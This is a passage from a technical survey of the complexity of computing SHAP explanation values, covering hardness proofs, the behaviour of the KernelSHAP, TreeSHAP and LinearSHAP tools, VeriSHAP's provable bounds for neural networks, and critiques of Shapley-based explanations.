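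Exact computation therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, but the exponent grows with that number, so this result is of little use for a forest with hundreds of trees. Bassan and colleagues also show that the problem is #W[1]-hard, so there is probably no algorithm whose exponent stays the same as trees are added. They conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones.

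Computing SHAP values is #P-complete even for a single linear classifier. With low-precision weights, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for one linear classifier, but it remains #P-hard for a vote among many.

### Neural networks and dummy players

For neural networks, Marzouk and colleagues use a problem from the theory of voting. In a weighted majority game, each player has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A player is a dummy if adding its votes never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. If three players have 4, 4 and 1 votes and the quota is 8, the third player is a dummy, because the other two can contribute 0, 4 or 8 votes to a coalition, and one more vote never changes whether it wins. If the quota is 5, the third player is not a dummy, because it can turn a losing coalition with 4 votes into a winning one. Deciding whether a player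 is a dummy is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in coNP.

The researchers turn the game into a network with a single sigmoid neuron, which is the same as a logistic regression model. Each player becomes a feature, and their votes become its weight. The input is all ones and the reference is all zeros, so a coalition of features has the same total as the matching coalition of players. The neuron's output is

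$$f=\sigma\!\left(2\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\Bigl(\text{votes}-q+\tfrac12\Bigr)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve, $q$ is the quota and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The output is at least $1-\varepsilon$ for a winning coalition and at most $\varepsilon$ for a losing one.

If a player is a dummy, adding the corresponding feature never changes the output by more than $\varepsilon$, so its baseline SHAP value is at most $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, adding the player turns at least one coalition from losing to winning, which raises the output by at least $1-2\varepsilon$. No other coalition can lower the SHAP value, because votes are never negative. With $N$ players, the smallest Shapley weight is $1/C$, where $C=N\binom{N-1}{\lfloor (N-1)/2\rfloor}$, so the SHAP value is at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/C$. This is greater than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon<1/(C+2)$.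 The paper uses $\varepsilon=1/(C+1)$, which is slightly too large because its proof uses a lower bound of $1-\varepsilon$ on the rise, but a smaller $\varepsilon$ fixes this.

Baseline SHAP doesn't average over data, and evaluating one neuron takes very little time, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of coalitions. The same argument applies to a linear classifier, which can represent the game exactly. A recurrent network with ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with 0, can do so too by reading the features one by one and keeping a running total of the votes.

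However, the proof depends on extremely small differences in SHAP values. With 50 players, $C$ is about $3\times10^{15}$, so telling whether a player is a dummy might require computing its SHAP value to 15 or more decimal places. The theorem rules out a fast exact method, but not a fast method that is accurate to two decimal places.

### Counting what a recurrent network accepts

For interventional SHAP, Marzouk and colleagues start from the closest string problem, which is NP-hard in general. Given several strings of the same length and a number $k$, the task is to decide whether some string differs from each of them in at most $k$ positions. With $k=1$, the only solution for 000, 011 and 110 is 010, while 000 and 111 have no solution.

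The researchers build a recurrent ReLU network that reads a candidate string and counts the positions where it differs from each given string. At the end, the network subtracts $k$ from each count and replaces negative results with 0. It outputs 1 if all the results are 0, so it accepts exactly the solutions.

Suppose all binary strings are equally likely and we explain the network's prediction for 000 in the first example. The network rejects 000 and accepts one of the eight strings, so its average output is 1/8. The SHAP values must add up to the prediction minus this average, which is 0 − 1/8 = −1/8. If the closest string problem had no solution, they would add up to 0. Computing all the SHAP values and adding them up therefore solves the problem.

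This result holds even though the features are independent. Exact interventional SHAP is also #P-hard for neural networks in general, with narrow binarized networks among the few exceptions. Boetius and colleagues therefore work with provable bounds.

### Can the values be approximated?

Some quantities are hard to compute exactly but easy to approximate. For example, a fast randomized algorithm can estimate how many inputs satisfy a DNF formula. Arenas and colleagues prove that SHAP values for DNF formulas probably can't be approximated this way.

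Their theorem concerns relative error. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can take any DNF formula and, with probability at least 3/4, return an answer that differs from the true SHAP value by at most $\varepsilon$ times its size. RP is a class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly with limited errors, and most theorists believe that it is smaller than NP. The result holds for every fixed $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, so the problem remains hard even if the answer may be off by 99% of the true value. It also holds when all inputs are equally likely.

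One proof shows that approximating SHAP values is at least as hard as deciding whether a DNF formula is always true, which is coNP-complete. The proof adds a new feature $x$ to the formula as another alternative. If the formula was already true for every input, $x$ never matters and its SHAP value is 0. Otherwise, its value for an input with $x=1$ is positive. If the true value is 0, the only answer within the allowed error is 0, so an approximation algorithm could distinguish the two cases.

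The researchers also prove the result for much simpler formulas, whose alternatives each have at most two conditions, none negated. It's easy to check whether such a formula is always true, so they use a graph problem instead. Each feature stands for a node, and the formula is true if two of the chosen nodes have no edge between them. The choices that make it false are cliques, sets of nodes that are all connected to one another. After $x$ is added as another alternative, the SHAP value of $x$ is a weighted count of the cliques.

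It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of $m$ nodes from those whose largest clique has at most $m/3$. Replacing each node with $r$ connected copies turns a clique of $s$ nodes into $(2^r-1)^s$ cliques. With enough copies, the SHAP values for the two types of graph differ so much that even a very rough approximation could distinguish the graphs.

Small trees can check such alternatives, so the theorem also applies to classification ensembles. Ranking features can be intractable too. Arenas and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, can always decide which of two features has the smaller SHAP value. This holds even for DNF formulas without negation.

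The theorem doesn't rule out estimating SHAP values with a small absolute error. If a classifier outputs 0 or 1 and the features are independent, we can sample random orders and random inputs and average how much a feature changes the output. By a standard bound, about 42,000 samples are enough to keep the error below 0.01 with probability 3/4, no matter how many features there are. This gives a good estimate of a SHAP value of 0.3 but can't distinguish a value of 0.0001 from 0.

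### Tractable and hard cases

The table covers local SHAP. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Baseline SHAP is interventional SHAP with the reference input as the only row of the dataset, so if baseline SHAP is hard for a type of model, interventional SHAP with datasets or HMMs is hard too.

| Model | Baseline | Interventional or conditional, independent features | Interventional, dataset or HMM | Conditional, dataset or HMM |
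|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, regression ensembles, weighted automata | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Additive regression, few values per feature or splines | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
| Additive regression, neural networks as functions and many values per feature | polynomial | hard | polynomial for datasets | hard |
| Fixed number of voting trees | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | hard |
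| Any number of voting trees | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Linear and additive classifiers, low-precision coefficients and few values per feature | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial for datasets | hard |
| Linear and additive classifiers in general | hard | hard | hard | hard |
| Sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks | hard | hard | hard | hard |

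## What do the results mean for trust in KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and LinearSHAP?

KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and LinearSHAP are in the open-source SHAP library. KernelSHAP works with any model, including the hard ones in the table above, but only estimates the values. TreeSHAP handles tree models and LinearSHAP handles linear models, for which exact computation can be fast. Each tool's settings determine which version of SHAP it computes. Background data means the rows a tool uses to fill in missing features.

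| Tool and setting | Version of SHAP | Exact or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | interventional | estimated |
| TreeSHAP with background data | interventional | exact for sums of trees |
| TreeSHAP without background data | in general neither conditional nor interventional | exact only for its own rule |
| LinearSHAP, default formula | interventional | exact |
| LinearSHAP, correlated features | conditional, assuming a normal distribution | estimated |

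### KernelSHAP

The documentation of SHAP describes KernelSHAP as a weighted linear regression. Each coalition becomes a row of ones and zeros that shows which features are known, and the regression predicts the coalition's value from this row. The fit must be exact for the empty and the full coalition. Every other coalition $S$ gets the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With these weights, the coefficients of a regression on all coalitions are the SHAP values. There are usually too many coalitions to include them all, so KernelSHAP uses a sample, and its coefficients are estimates. Boetius and colleagues point out that a single run does not show how much the estimates vary.

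These estimates can still be good even though exact values are hard to compute, but the order of two nearly equal values may be due to chance. Users can repeat the calculation with new samples to see which differences are larger than the variation between runs.

Rerunning SHAP with the same background rows doesn't reveal errors that come from the choice of rows. Interventional SHAP is an average of baseline SHAP over the background rows, so 100 random rows give only an estimate of the average over the whole population. If a feature's baseline SHAP value has a standard deviation of 0.3 across rows, this estimate has a standard error of 0.03. TreeSHAP has this sampling error too, even though it computes the average over the chosen rows exactly.

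### TreeSHAP

With background data, TreeSHAP compares the input with one background row at a time and looks at each leaf of the tree separately. Suppose $a$ of the features tested on the path to a leaf pass their tests only with the input's value, $b$ pass only with the row's value, and the rest pass with either. A coalition then leads to this leaf exactly when it contains all of the $a$ features and none of the $b$ features.

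If we add features in a random order, each of the $a$ features has probability $(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$ of opening the path by coming after the other $a-1$ and before all $b$, so it receives that fraction of the leaf's value. Each of the $b$ features closes the path with probability $a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$ and receives that fraction with a minus sign. TreeSHAP sums these contributions over all leaves and averages them over the rows, without listing the coalitions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives the first complete proof that the interventional algorithm is correct.

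Without background data, TreeSHAP uses the number of training examples that went down each branch, which is stored in the tree. When a node tests a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by these counts. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that this doesn't give the conditional average. Their example has six rows with two binary features: 00 twice, 01 once, 10 once and 11 twice. Suppose a tree returns 1 only when both features are 1, and we want to explain the input (1, 1).

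| Method | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Interventional | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | (1/3, 1/3) |
| Branch counts, tree tests feature 1 first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | (5/12, 1/4) |
| Branch counts, tree tests feature 2 first | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | (1/4, 5/12) |

The branch counts favour whichever feature the tree tests first, even though both trees make the same predictions. The library can check that SHAP values add up correctly, but this wouldn't reveal the problem because all four pairs add up to 2/3.

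The default setting has been "auto" since version 0.47, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). SHAP's documentation says that this setting selects the interventional method if the user provides background data, and otherwise uses the branch counts. A user who passes only the model therefore gets values that can depend on the order of the tests. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows and says the running time grows linearly with their number.

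Two published statements about computing exact SHAP values for decision trees on a dataset are both correct, though they seem to conflict, because they concern different versions of SHAP. Van den Broeck and colleagues write that TreeSHAP "cannot be fixed" to compute exact conditional SHAP values in polynomial time. Marzouk and colleagues list the interventional version as a polynomial-time case. Adding background data gives exact interventional values, but it can't turn TreeSHAP into a fast, exact method for conditional ones.

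For classifiers, it also matters which output TreeSHAP explains. Random forests in the scikit-learn library return the average of the trees' probabilities, which is an easy case. For two-class models in XGBoost, a library for boosted trees, TreeSHAP by default explains the log-odds, the sum of the trees' outputs, which the model then converts to a probability using an S-shaped curve. The values are exact for this sum, but they don't show how much each feature contributes to the probability.

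TreeSHAP can also explain the probability itself, but this requires background data. Converting the output to a probability makes exact values hard to compute, even with a single background row. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this option can be exact for every model, even if its values always add up to the right total.

### LinearSHAP

For a linear model, SHAP's documentation gives the formula $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}[z_i])$ and presents it as the result of assuming independent features. The formula gives correct interventional values even when features are correlated, so users need the assumption only if they also want to read those values as conditional ones. Marzouk and colleagues nonetheless count relaxing it among the benefits of their algorithm. For logistic regression, the formula explains the log-odds, not the probability.

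LinearSHAP also has an option for correlated features. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* explains that this option computes conditional SHAP values, assuming the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. Suppose the model returns $x_1$, both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For the input (1, 1), the default gives the values (1, 0). The correlated option gives (0.6, 0.4), because knowing that $x_2=1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.8. With many features there are too many coalitions to go through, so the library estimates the averages it needs, by default from 1,000 samples.

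Janzing and colleagues prefer interventional SHAP in general, but Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the application. For example, a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about an outcome may prefer (0.6, 0.4).

### What hidden Markov models would add

TreeSHAP fills in missing features from actual rows. The algorithm by Marzouk and colleagues also accepts an HMM, so a user could fit a distribution to all the available data and compute exact interventional values for it. This would avoid the sampling error of a small background dataset and cover plausible combinations of features that no row contains. For example, twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, and 1,000 rows can contain at most 0.1% of them.

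The researchers suggest that modelling the distribution better could make explanations more faithful, but an HMM that fits the data poorly introduces its own error. The values would also remain interventional, so the model would still run on unrealistic mixtures of known and missing features. For most users of tree models, adding background rows is probably the easier way to reduce sampling error, because TreeSHAP's running time grows only in proportion to the number of rows. The HMM algorithm's running time grows much faster in the worst case.

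### VeriSHAP: bounds for neural networks

For neural networks, Boetius and colleagues developed VeriSHAP, which computes a lower and an upper bound on each SHAP value. These bounds are certain to contain the true value, unlike the margin of error of a random sample. The algorithm divides the coalitions into groups, so that all coalitions in a group include certain features and leave out certain others. It then bounds how much the feature of interest can change the output within each group.

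To combine these bounds, VeriSHAP needs the total Shapley weight of each group. If a group fixes $s$ features, of which $r$ are included, this weight is

$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

A network with one ReLU neuron, $f(x)=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2+x_3-1)$, shows how a SHAP value can be bounded. With the input (1, 1, 1) and the reference (0, 0, 0), adding feature 1 to a coalition raises the output by between 0 and 1, so the feature's SHAP value is also in that range.

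VeriSHAP might then split the coalitions by whether they include feature 2, which gives two halves with a total weight of 1/2 each. In the half with feature 2, the sum inside the brackets is never negative, so feature 1 always adds exactly 1. This half needs no further splitting, and the bounds are now 1/2 and 1. Splitting the other half by feature 3 leaves two single coalitions. Feature 1 adds 1 to {3}, which has weight 1/6, and nothing to the empty coalition. The bounds meet at 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

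For larger networks, VeriSHAP gets its bounds from methods that other researchers developed for neural network verification, which proves that a network's output stays within certain limits. The simplest of these methods passes intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, if $u$ and $v$ are between 0 and 1, $2u-v$ is between −1 and 2, and a ReLU neuron changes that range to 0 to 2. VeriSHAP mostly uses a method that gives tighter bounds by passing linear functions through the network. VeriSHAP keeps splitting the groups of coalitions that contribute most to the gap between the bounds. In the worst case, it has to split until every group contains a single coalition.

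### How well VeriSHAP works

The researchers tested VeriSHAP on a convolutional network that recognizes handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They explained the network's score for "4" on an image of a "2", treating the image as an 8 × 8 grid of patches and using an all-zero reference. There are $2^{64}$ coalitions of patches, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$, but VeriSHAP found the exact SHAP values in 34 seconds. After 25 seconds, its bounds on the values were tight enough to show the main pattern.

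VeriSHAP succeeded because the output was constant across large groups of coalitions. The setup probably helped, since most of an MNIST image is black. A black patch looks the same in the image and in an all-black reference, so it has no effect on the output. VeriSHAP took 512 rounds with at most 4,096 splits each, or at most about two million splits.

The researchers also trained small networks with one to three hidden layers of at most 64 neurons on tabular data. They explained ten inputs per dataset, using 100 background rows and a limit of 600 seconds. The table compares VeriSHAP with the SHAP library's own exact method, which goes through every coalition. "Within 10%" means the midpoint between the bounds is off by at most 10% of the network's output.

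| Dataset | Features | Going through all coalitions | VeriSHAP, exact | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 20 s | 19 s | 16 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 25 s | 20 s | 17 s |
| Auto | 25 | out of memory | 316 s | 213 s | 81 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | no result | 322 s | 49 s |
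| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | no result | no result | 13 s |

VeriSHAP was slower on the smallest problems but could handle larger ones. It computed exact values for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions and bounds within 10% for up to $2^{60}$. But with 60 features, each feature's equal share of the output would be less than 2%, so an error of 10% can hide the sign and order of most SHAP values. In a separate test on one sonar input, VeriSHAP reduced the error to 1.13% in 400 seconds. On three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, it failed to produce tight bounds.

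Boetius and colleagues also compared VeriSHAP with KernelSHAP and TreeMSR, a newer estimator that fits a tree model to sampled coalition values and then corrects for that model's errors. They ran each estimator 100 times on three datasets, with as many samples as the graphics card's memory allowed. Neither was as accurate as VeriSHAP. On the mushroom data, VeriSHAP computed exact values in 25 seconds, while the 100 KernelSHAP runs took 346 seconds in total, or about 3.5 seconds each. KernelSHAP is therefore still faster when a rough answer is enough.

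Researchers can also use exact values to test estimators on networks with more features than before. In these tests, LeverageSHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP that samples more of the coalitions that matter most to the regression, had smaller errors than KernelSHAP. TreeMSR's performance varied widely between datasets. Earlier tests with many features had used tree models, which may suit TreeMSR because it also relies on trees.

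### Why hardness doesn't rule out these successes

The hardness results concern only the worst case. VeriSHAP's running time is roughly the number of groups it examines multiplied by the time needed to bound each one. A linear model needs only one group, because a feature's effect is the same for every coalition. A ReLU network is linear within each of its regions, so a few splits may be enough if the regions are large. The networks in the hardness proofs encode difficult problems in their weights and can require an exponential number of groups.

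The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. On the mushroom data, the researchers trained networks with up to 32,768 neurons in one hidden layer, and VeriSHAP's running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. The larger networks had probably learned much the same function as the smaller ones. Users can also recognize difficult cases early. Across the tabular datasets, the width of the first bounds predicted well how many groups VeriSHAP needed to get within 10% (correlation 0.956 on logarithmic scales).

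Another way around the hardness is to explain a simpler model. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2025) presents TN-SHAP, which fits a tensor network to a model's behaviour near an input and computes the network's SHAP values. These values are exact for the tensor network but not necessarily for the original model. If the two models' coalition values never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, their SHAP values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. A good fit on sampled coalitions doesn't guarantee that the difference stays within $\varepsilon$ on all the others.

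### Can exact SHAP values mislead?

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue in *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2024) that even exact SHAP values can mislead people about which features matter. They consider a feature relevant if it belongs to a set of features that guarantees the prediction and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. For some classifiers, a relevant feature has a SHAP value of 0 while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value.

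For example, suppose a model returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it returns 4 if $x_2=0$ and 0 if $x_2=1$. All four inputs are equally likely, and we explain the input (1, 1). Feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. The coalition values are $v(\emptyset)=3/2$, $v(\{1\})=1$, $v(\{2\})=1/2$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$. Adding feature 1 first lowers the value by 1/2, and adding it second raises the value by 1/2, so its SHAP value is 0. The SHAP value of feature 2 is −1/2.

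If 0, 1 and 4 are just names for classes, averaging them makes no sense, so the SHAP values are meaningless. If they are amounts of money, the SHAP values correctly describe how the output differs from its average of 3/2. But even then, a SHAP value of 0 for feature 1 doesn't mean that the feature doesn't matter.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva propose a fix in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) that keeps the Shapley formula but changes the value function. A coalition is now worth 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the example, the SHAP values become (1, 0). An irrelevant feature always gets 0, because adding it never turns a coalition that doesn't guarantee the prediction into one that does. For a neural network, however, computing the value of even one coalition can be a hard verification problem.

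Boetius and colleagues acknowledge such criticisms. They write that they aim to compute provably exact values for a widely used method, not to defend SHAP's axioms, the principles that justify the Shapley formula. They also say VeriSHAP could be extended to other value functions, including the one by Létoffé and colleagues. Bassan and Huang have since worked together on a 2026 paper about other formal explanations, such as sets of features that guarantee a prediction.
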